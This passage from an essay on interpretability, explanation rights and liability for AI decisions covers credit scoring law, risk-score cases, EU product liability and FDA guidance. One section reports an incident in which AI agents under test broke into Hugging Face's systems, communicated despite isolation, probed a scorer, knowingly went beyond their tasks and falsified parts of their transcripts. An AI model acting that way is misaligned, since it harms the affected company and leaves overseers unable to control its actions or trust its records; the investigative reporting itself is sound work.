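The explanation still leaves out a lot. In the calculation above, income went up while the debt ratio stayed fixed, but the ratio is itself a percentage of income, so a pay rise would lower it. If her repayments stay at 18,000 and her income is *y* thousand, her score is

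$$500+2y-\frac{5400}{y}$$

which reaches 460 when *y* is about 42.9. A rise of less than 3,000 would have been enough, and the counterfactual told her 7,500. To give good advice, the lender has to know how the inputs affect one another in the world, and the scoring formula doesn't contain that information.

The applicant also can't learn from the counterfactual why the threshold is 460 or the weight on debt is −3, or whether the lender applies the same rule to other people. And the counterfactual describes the current model, which the lender may replace before she pays off her debts.

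### What European law requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is an important ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on what a refused person can demand. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that, contrary to the assessment, showed she had very good credit.

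One Austrian court found that the agency owed the customer more information, and another had to decide what this meant in practice. The second court's expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check what the agency told her.

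Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, were at issue. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

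The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they can't understand the reasons for it. This is the first step in the argument for interpretability. The Court derived it from the purpose of the law and cited no evidence on what people do with explanations.

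The required explanation is fairly modest. The agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and the complexity of the calculation is no excuse. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In a case like this one, the national court could find it sufficient to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Telling our loan applicant that "a debt ratio of 40 would have been enough" might therefore satisfy the law, even though giving her only the scoring formula might not.

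The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so the agency could not comply by giving a sensible account of some other calculation. If its real assessment differed from the score it sent, it had to explain the difference.

The Austrian court worried that companies could supply false information if there were no way to check their explanations. The ruling solves part of this problem. A person can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator that has the material can compare the explanation with the real calculation, which the customer usually cannot do. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

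The right covers only decisions that involve no real human judgement. An earlier judgment, SCHUFA (2023), makes it harder to evade. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. A bank may still fall outside Article 22 if its staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence.

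### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those remaining cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, even if a person takes the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

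The wording requires an explanation of the decision and of the system's part in it. A bank could perhaps comply by telling the applicant that its officer relied mainly on the score, that the score was 15 points too low, and that her debt ratio was the main reason. To identify the debt ratio as the main reason, the bank would need to know something about the model, but much less than a mechanistic interpretability researcher would want to know.

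People seem to have had the right in Article 86 since August 2026, though the start date is hard to establish. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed parts of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems of this type (Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III) apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not delay. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that the Omnibus changes only the dates of obligations it specifically addresses.

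However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. Both readings seem arguable, and the courts may have to choose between them.

According to Osborne Clarke, high-risk systems already on the market when the delayed rules begin fall under the amended Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its old scoring model could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

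### American lenders and the choice of reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which long predates concerns about neural networks, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. In its example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

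The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied this to complex models in a 2022 circular. It said a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular interprets a duty set by statute, so withdrawing the circular would not by itself remove the duty.

The commentary accepts more than one method for picking the main reasons from a score. The lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose that people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 60, a debt ratio of 40 and one late payment, which gives a score of exactly 460. The refused applicant's attributions are then as follows.

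| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −40 |
| Debt ratio | −45 | −15 |
| Late payments | +40 | +40 |
| Total | −25 | −15 |

The first method gives debt as the main reason, and the second gives income. Both calculations are correct and of a kind acceptable under the commentary.

The disagreement is worse for black boxes, because inputs can interact, as debt and late payments did in the neural network, and because attribution methods often give different results for the same prediction. A lender with several defensible explanations can send the applicant whichever one makes the lender look best.

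This objection applies to the usual remedy for black boxes, which is to attach a post-hoc explanation and treat its output as the lender's reasons. If another method would have produced different reasons, it is unclear why anyone should be bound by these. One reply is that different explanations can all be true. Our applicant could have passed with either a higher income or less debt, and a letter that mentioned both would not mislead her. A letter can easily cover three inputs, but with 300 the lender has to leave nearly all of them out, and the applicant sees only the ones that the explanation method ranks highest.

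A regulator could reduce the problem by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. The lender could then no longer choose them, though the regulator's choice would still be partly arbitrary. Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual by running the altered application, but many counterfactuals are true, so a lender could still choose between them. A lender using the points score can avoid much of the problem by publishing the whole rule and letting the applicant calculate her own score.

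### Two American rulings on secret scores

US courts have reached different results when people challenged scores they couldn't examine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence given by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The company that made it treated the weights as a trade secret. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy and that using it violated his right to due process.

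The court upheld the sentence, saying that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for it. But the court limited how judges could use such scores in future. Reports must warn judges about the tool's secrecy and other weaknesses, a score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

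Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district used a private company's statistical estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over a poor estimate. The company kept its code secret even from the district, so nobody in Houston could recalculate a score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code might make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. It allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

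The two results are easier to reconcile if we compare what each decision-maker could offer in place of the missing explanation. The Wisconsin judge could point to Loomis's record and conduct, which Loomis could dispute in the ordinary way. The Houston district had relied on the score itself and could neither defend nor check it. The Wisconsin solution is still not entirely satisfactory, because a judge may be swayed by a score and then sincerely list other factors that would have supported the same sentence.

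The problem in both cases was secrecy more than complexity. If the company in Houston had released its code and data, an expert working for a teacher could have recalculated the score, even if the teacher never understood the statistics. A clear explanation of how the method worked would not have revealed that somebody had typed in the wrong test results. The Houston case is therefore good evidence that people need to be able to verify a score, but weak evidence that they need an interpretable model.

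### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) distinguish two things lawyers mean by giving reasons. An explanation identifies the factors that led to a decision, and a justification shows why the decision is right. Some philosophers hold that an applicant who is refused needs only the justification. They reject the first step of the argument for interpretability because they think the reasons that matter to the applicant are not facts about the model.

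They argue from the fact that most models work with proxies. Suppose the lender's network marks down people with old cars because such people have defaulted more often. The car is then part of the true explanation for a refusal, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone decide whether the refusal was right. The refusal might be right because the applicant would have too little money left after repayments to get through a bad month, which she can dispute with a bank statement. So these philosophers think it would be enough for a second system to supply a sound argument for the decision, even if the first system didn't use that argument.

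A good argument for a decision could conceal a bad process. Suppose the network's effective cutoff is 460 points for most applicants but 480 for those in one district. The lender rejects an applicant from that district who scores 470, and writes to her that her savings are too small. That standard would be reasonable if applied to everyone, but the lender approves people elsewhere with the same savings.

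Defenders of the view answer that an auditor could discover this by comparing the stated justifications across many cases, without inspecting the model. They add that inspecting it would not settle whether the lender is being fair. A formula may include the district because it predicts repayment, and people would still have to argue about whether that use is acceptable. This seems right but incomplete. A regulator with all the letters could catch the lender, but the applicant can't tell from her one letter that her neighbours across the river face a lower threshold.

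She also can't plan around a justification unconnected to the model. She might save for a year, apply again and be refused for the same hidden reason. The philosophers answer that a human official makes the final decision and will approve the loan once no good argument for refusing it remains. This relies heavily on the official's ability to recognise a poor argument, which Marusich and colleagues' experiment with persuasive narratives gives some reason to doubt. In a fully automated decision, there is no official to reject the argument.

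Under the laws described above, a justification can't replace an explanation either. The European ruling requires disclosure of the principles actually applied, and the American commentary requires disclosure of the car's age even when its relevance is unclear. But the philosophers are right that a faithful explanation may not answer the most important question, which is whether the decision was reasonable. The applicant can learn exactly how the lender calculated her score and still need the lender to defend the rule before she can contest it.

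### Can a machine give reasons, and can people?

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that having to give reasons leads courts and officials to better and fairer decisions, helps people challenge those decisions, respects both parties as people who can reason, and strengthens the authority of whoever decides. In their view, explanations of AI systems serve only the last of these purposes well. Having to write an opinion makes a judge think harder about the case, but a network calculates the same output whether or not another program explains it afterwards. The explanation can still make people accept the decision, which is dangerous when the explanation is unreliable or manipulative. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could in some cases do people more harm than good.

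This is a good objection to explanations that a program adds at the last moment. However, people choose the model's inputs, approve it and decide how to use it, and a duty to explain can influence those decisions. A bank that must tell customers it refused them because their car is old may decide to leave the car out of the model. This would be a benefit of a right to explanation, provided the explanations are faithful. How often a duty to explain changes such decisions is an empirical question.

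The point about challenging decisions is harder to answer. As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note, a legal reason typically appeals to a rule or principle broader than the case at hand. A lender that tells an applicant "debt took 45 points off your score" commits itself to nothing about the next applicant. Even "a debt ratio of 40 would have been enough" holds only for someone with the same income and payment record. A person with an income of 50, a ratio of 45 and no late payments scores 465 and gets the loan. If the rejected applicant hears about that person, she may reasonably suspect unfair treatment, and only the full scoring rule will show her that the lender has been consistent.

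But people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. A loan officer may say, and honestly believe, that they rejected an applicant because of debt when the real reason was the applicant's accent. Jurors usually give no reasons at all, and the law relies on other safeguards, such as their deliberations with one another. One objection to the last step of the original argument is that a model's opacity can't by itself make its user unaccountable, since we hold loan officers to account without being able to inspect their brains.

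The usual reply is correct that an officer can answer further questions and suffer consequences for a bad answer, but the lender's staff can also answer questions about a model they chose. They can say what data it uses, how they tested it, who checks complaints and who can reverse a refusal. They can do this without following the calculation inside the network, although they will need some account of the particular case if the applicant asks what she should change.

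A faulty model may affect every application a lender receives, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the applications that officer handles. A model is also easier to test, because an auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the district. This would not work with an officer who remembers the first application. The comparison with people shows that a lender can be accountable without fully understanding its model, but it also gives us reason to demand more testing of the model than we could demand of an officer.

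## When a model does harm, does interpretability help settle who is liable?

A person who wants compensation for harm usually has to prove that somebody was at fault or supplied a defective product, that she suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused it. Advocates of interpretability argue that a good claim can fail when the model is a black box, because nobody can show what went wrong inside it.

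In a hypothetical misdiagnosis, a woman with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray, the hospital's software reports nothing suspicious, and the doctor sends her home. Ten months later another doctor finds a lung tumour that has spread. She can sue the doctor for negligence or the software's manufacturer for a defective product.

If a doctor relies on software that misses a tumour, the patient must show that the doctor took less care than a competent doctor would have. If the tumour is obvious on the X-ray, another radiologist can say so, and nobody needs to understand the software. If it is faint, the doctor will answer that the software had good test results and gave no sign of being wrong in this case. The patient can't easily show that the doctor should have known better, because she can't identify what the doctor could have known about the software's mistake.

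A defect is harder to prove without seeing how the software works. One missed tumour isn't enough, since software that finds 95 tumours in every 100 still misses five. The patient needs to show that this miss came from something worse than the ordinary error rate, and she has only one output as evidence. The software's opacity hardly affects the proof of damage, because doctors can estimate how much the ten-month delay worsened her prospects without knowing anything about the software. But it does make causation harder to prove, because even if she finds a defect, the software might have missed this tumour without it.

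### Estimating the cause from error rates

Suppose the manufacturer trained the software almost entirely on images from fixed X-ray machines. It misses 5% of tumours on those images and 20% on images from portable machines, and the patient's image came from a portable machine. If well-trained software would miss 5% on both, then 15 of every 20 misses on portable images are due to the poor training, and the chance that it caused this one is 75%. In general, if *r*₁ is the miss rate with the defect and *r*₀ the rate without it, the chance is

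$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

which exceeds one half when the defect more than doubles the miss rate.

The formula assumes that the defect never helps the software find a tumour, and its result is very sensitive to *r*₀. Portable images may be harder to read. If well-trained software would miss 12% of tumours on them, the chance that the defect caused the miss falls to 40%, and a patient who must show that this is more likely than not will lose. Her expert cannot estimate *r*₀ from a heat map of her X-ray and needs the manufacturer's test results or a copy of the software.

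A better explanation might give her evidence about her own case. For example, a researcher might find a unit in the network that responds to the label portable machines print on the image, switch that unit off, and see that the software then detects the tumour. That would be far more convincing than an error rate, but the expert could get much the same evidence by covering the label and running the image again.

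### Presumptions in the new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the law on defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous directive of 1985. (The original text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed to "after 8 December".)

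Under the new directive, the patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she has made her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. According to the directive's recitals (the statement of reasons at the front), the manufacturer may also have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has. Here that could mean a table of miss rates by type of X-ray machine.

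The court must also presume some things that the patient has not fully proved.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | The defect |
| The patient shows that the software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The defect |
| The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage | The defect |
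| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for black boxes. The recitals list machine learning among the things that can make proof too difficult, along with a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make it so.

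These presumptions remove most of the patient's need for an explanation. She still has to show that a defect and a causal link are likely, and the miss rates could be enough for that. Some national courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, so a 75% chance might meet the likelihood standard here but not their usual one, though she would probably still lose at 40%.

The manufacturer may now want an explanation more than the patient does, because it could use one to rebut any of the presumptions. It may escape liability if it can show that the hospital's image viewer had cropped out the tumour, but may have to pay if it has no idea why the software missed the tumour. Good test results might also rebut the presumption, however, and some manufacturers will find it cheaper to insure themselves than to understand their models.

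According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although member states may restrict this defence for some products. The test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge then accessible, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. Progress in interpretability could therefore make more manufacturers liable, because a manufacturer will struggle to argue that a fault was undiscoverable if it never tried a reliable published method for finding it.

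A mistake by the doctor doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If several companies supplied parts of the product, the patient can claim the whole sum from any that are liable and leave them to settle their shares. An explanation of how the product failed may be more useful in the dispute between the companies, where the legal presumptions in the patient's favour are no longer at issue.

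The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The refused loan applicant can't use it, because it doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination alone. Its coverage of online products is also somewhat uncertain. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* says that the directive covers software supplied as a service but not a genuine service, and that the Court of Justice has yet to rule on where the line falls.

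### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The patient's negligence claim against her doctor still falls under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based mainly on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants need, let courts demand evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation in some circumstances. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition to EU regulation of AI may have influenced the decision to withdraw the proposal, but adds that its prospects had already looked unpromising. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)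 dates the official notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

The withdrawal probably makes little difference to this patient. According to a policy brief by the think tank cep, the proposal excluded cases where an AI system merely provided information for a decision, and here a doctor made the decision. The proposal could have mattered more to people whose losses fall outside product liability, since the European Commission intended it to cover any type of damage and victim.

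### Medical software that doctors can check

Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is something like interpretability, because the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The software must also work from medical information, support a professional's decision, and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

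The chest X-ray software could never qualify, however good its explanations were, because it analyses an image. But a program that used the woman's age, symptoms and smoking history to recommend against a scan might qualify.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To let a doctor review the basis of a recommendation, it suggests a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also wants the output to identify relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA thinks it helps doctors to see how the logic applied to the patient, but doesn't ask that they be able to follow the whole calculation, so a well-documented neural network could perhaps qualify. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers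 may meet the condition in other ways.

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main relaxation is for software that gives only one recommendation, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

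The FDA moved its policy on urgent decisions but changed it little. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to discuss urgency under the condition about supporting a decision, and now does so under the condition about independent review, because a doctor in an emergency won't have time to review anything. A program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests can therefore escape regulation, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours cannot. Covington complains that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

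The exemption from FDA review doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake, but it is based on the assumption that the doctor makes the decision. If the program wrongly advises against a scan, its manufacturer can argue that the doctor had all the information needed to disagree. The patient may also have less evidence to use against the manufacturer, because it never had to submit the program for FDA review.

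This division of responsibility would be fair if doctors who can review the basis of advice usually caught its errors. The experiment with radiologists gives little reason to think they do, because seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not make them less likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. The FDA recognises overreliance, which it calls automation bias, and says it gets worse when people must act urgently. But even outside an emergency, a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may not read the documentation.

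The new policy on single recommendations could add to the problem, because the doctor sees no alternative on the screen. The FDA could reply that showing alternatives nobody should choose would be worse. This is reasonable when there is only one good option, but somebody has to judge that before the software leaves the others out, and the doctor would need to notice if that judgement was wrong.

### Do explanations put the blame in the right place?

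An explanation may also change how responsible people feel for a decision, and people who feel less responsible may check less carefully. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw a model's answer and could then change their judgement. About half also saw SHAP attributions. Participants never learned which answers were correct. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered inputs until it was right only half the time.

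People who found the model more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome, and people who held it more responsible more often gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI and so increase overreliance. But they also found that among people with similar trust in the model and similar views of its responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these mistakes.

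The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than it sounds. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, and the explanations did make the model seem more transparent. But participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the tasks, so the links between these ratings are only correlations. Someone who had followed the model several times might decide afterwards that it was responsible. The correlation between seeing explanations and holding the model responsible was 0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

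The experiment also couldn't show whether anybody placed blame correctly, because no one was harmed and there was no right answer about who was responsible. But it suggests a worrying possibility, that a doctor who feels the software made the diagnosis may look at the X-ray less carefully while remaining just as liable. Matschak and colleagues note that legal systems don't treat AI systems as able to bear responsibility.

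Officials may also follow a model because it protects them. Springer Nature Communities' *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a researcher's summary of their own legal paper, argues this about risk scores such as COMPAS. A judge who follows a high score can call the decision scientific, while one who departs from it has to justify that personally. Post-hoc explanations add to this protection by supplying a convenient reason, such as "prior arrests", for what the score already recommended.

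The incentive can be strong enough to make people act against their own judgement. Suppose a doctor thinks that following the software carries a 10% chance of harming a patient and overriding it carries a 5% chance. If people would blame the doctor three times as much for harm that followed an override, the expected blame is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for following and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for overriding. The doctor can therefore expect less blame for following the software, despite believing that it doubles the patient's risk of harm.

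The summary recommends inherently interpretable models together with a right to contest their outputs. I doubt the models alone would stop officials from hiding behind a score, since "four points for prior arrests" is just as convenient an excuse when it comes from a published points table. A defendant could at least see the table and use the right to contest to challenge it. But officials' incentives change only if following bad advice hurts them as much as overriding good advice. The argument also depends on how courts and agencies work, and the summary gives no measurement of how often officials hide behind a score.

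### Records of design, testing and use

Liability often depends on what people did. A court hearing the X-ray case would want to know which images the manufacturer trained on, whether it tested portable machines separately, what it told the hospital, and what the doctor saw before deciding. Design files, test results and logs can show this directly. If the hospital has also kept the image and the exact version of the software, an expert can run the software on the image again.

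A post-hoc explanation answers few of these questions. Explanation methods also give conflicting results, so each side could hire an expert who uses a different method and show the court a different heat map. Even an undisputed heat map would not show whether the manufacturer had received complaints about portable machines.

Records have gaps because manufacturers don't keep test results for problems they never thought of. If the manufacturer never separated results from portable and fixed machines, an explanation that highlights the printed label could help the patient's expert decide what to test. The expert would then measure the miss rates, which would be stronger evidence in court than the explanation. Under the European directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the law requires it to record its operation and it has no means of doing so, which also gives manufacturers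 a reason to keep logs.

### What the Hugging Face logs established

In July 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had unusually rich records to work from. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and recorded reasoning.

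The messages showed that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The recorded reasoning gave evidence of motive, suggesting that the agents were trying more to find out how the test's automated scorer worked than to steal the answers. The agents also noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but went ahead anyway. Investigators could not easily have learned this from a list of commands. How far they can rely on the recorded reasoning depends on whether it is faithful to what the model computed.

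The records also missed some of the agents' communication, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says that, apart from the removals the account notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

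A court deciding whether OpenAI was at fault would need to establish what its staff knew beforehand and whether their precautions were reasonable. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems.

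## Can interpretability reveal mistakes that testing misses?

A manufacturer that never thought to test its software on portable X-ray machines may discover a fault only after patients are harmed. People hope to find such faults earlier by examining how a model works.

Ordinary testing can miss a model's faults, however careful it is. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and these machines print a label on each image. A company sets aside 1,000 of the hospital's images to test two models that detect pneumonia. The label appears on 480 of the 500 images that show pneumonia and on 20 of the 500 that don't. One model uses only the label and gets 960 images right. The other uses the appearance of the lungs and gets 900 right. The company would choose the first model, which would then classify every patient as healthy at a clinic whose machines print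 no label.

The label is a spurious cue, an input pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to that answer. Testing on 100,000 more images from the same hospital would only measure the 96% more precisely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that test data often contain the same cues as the training data, and that neural networks tend to rely on simple features rather than complex ones when both predict the answer.

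The company could expose the fault by looking separately at the 40 images where the label and the disease disagree. The label reader gets all 40 wrong, while the lung reader should get about 36 right. But nobody would divide the images this way without already suspecting the label. Checking for a suspected fault is fairly easy. It is harder to tell whether interpretability helps people discover faults they don't suspect.

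Researchers often call a model that relies on such a cue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people who questioned him, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. The investigators could observe only the horse's behaviour, so in this case testing was enough to reveal the mistake.

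### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case for interpretability comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

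Another method in the project learned if-then rules that people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules linked a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

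The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern from the same data, though nobody saw the networks use it. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting that input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have learned to send them home. The project went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change the weight it gave to asthma.

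Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used an additive model with pairwise terms:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and *g* converts the probability of death into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. People can plot each *f*ⱼ as a curve for one input and each *f*ᵢⱼ as a coloured grid for two. The procedure first fits the curves for single inputs, then searches the remaining errors for pairs that matter. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model has 56 terms.

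| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The additive model was at least as accurate as these alternatives, but the table omits the most important comparison, the old neural network. Caruana and colleagues say that network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

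The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and a doctor can see this on its graph and change it. Suppose the asthma term takes 0.3 off the log odds (an invented figure). A patient otherwise at the baseline of about 10% gets a predicted risk of 7.6%. Setting the term to zero restores the 10%, and redrawing it as +0.3 gives 13%, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and training again might work less well, because the new model could partly recover the asthma effect from wheezing, another input. The doctor can't determine from the data how large the corrected term should be, because the data show little about what happens to asthmatics who don't get intensive care.

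The asthma problem was already known, so finding it again doesn't show that a readable model can expose unsuspected faults. Better evidence comes from two other terms in the additive model, which made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective. In an abstract for a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers missed them because the rule learner had produced no such rules, and noticed them only when they saw the additive model. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

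The graphs also exposed a problem with the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and the records showed a rate of zero for 91% of patients and no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently somebody had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or missing.

This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs. The model had 4,456 terms, and they showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Such an inspection could easily miss a dangerous pattern, even though every term is readable.

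### Was the asthma model wrong?

One philosophical reply is that the case doesn't show a need for interpretability. Calling the model biased assumes that its purpose is to estimate patients' risk of dying without treatment. The data could not support that estimate for any patient, asthmatic or not, because all the outcomes reflected the care that patients had received. The low predicted risk for asthmatics is correct as a prediction of deaths under normal care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than normal care. The lesson would then be to work out which decisions the data can support, test the model on those and allow no other use. Reading the model might even do harm if doctors mistake its associations for causes.

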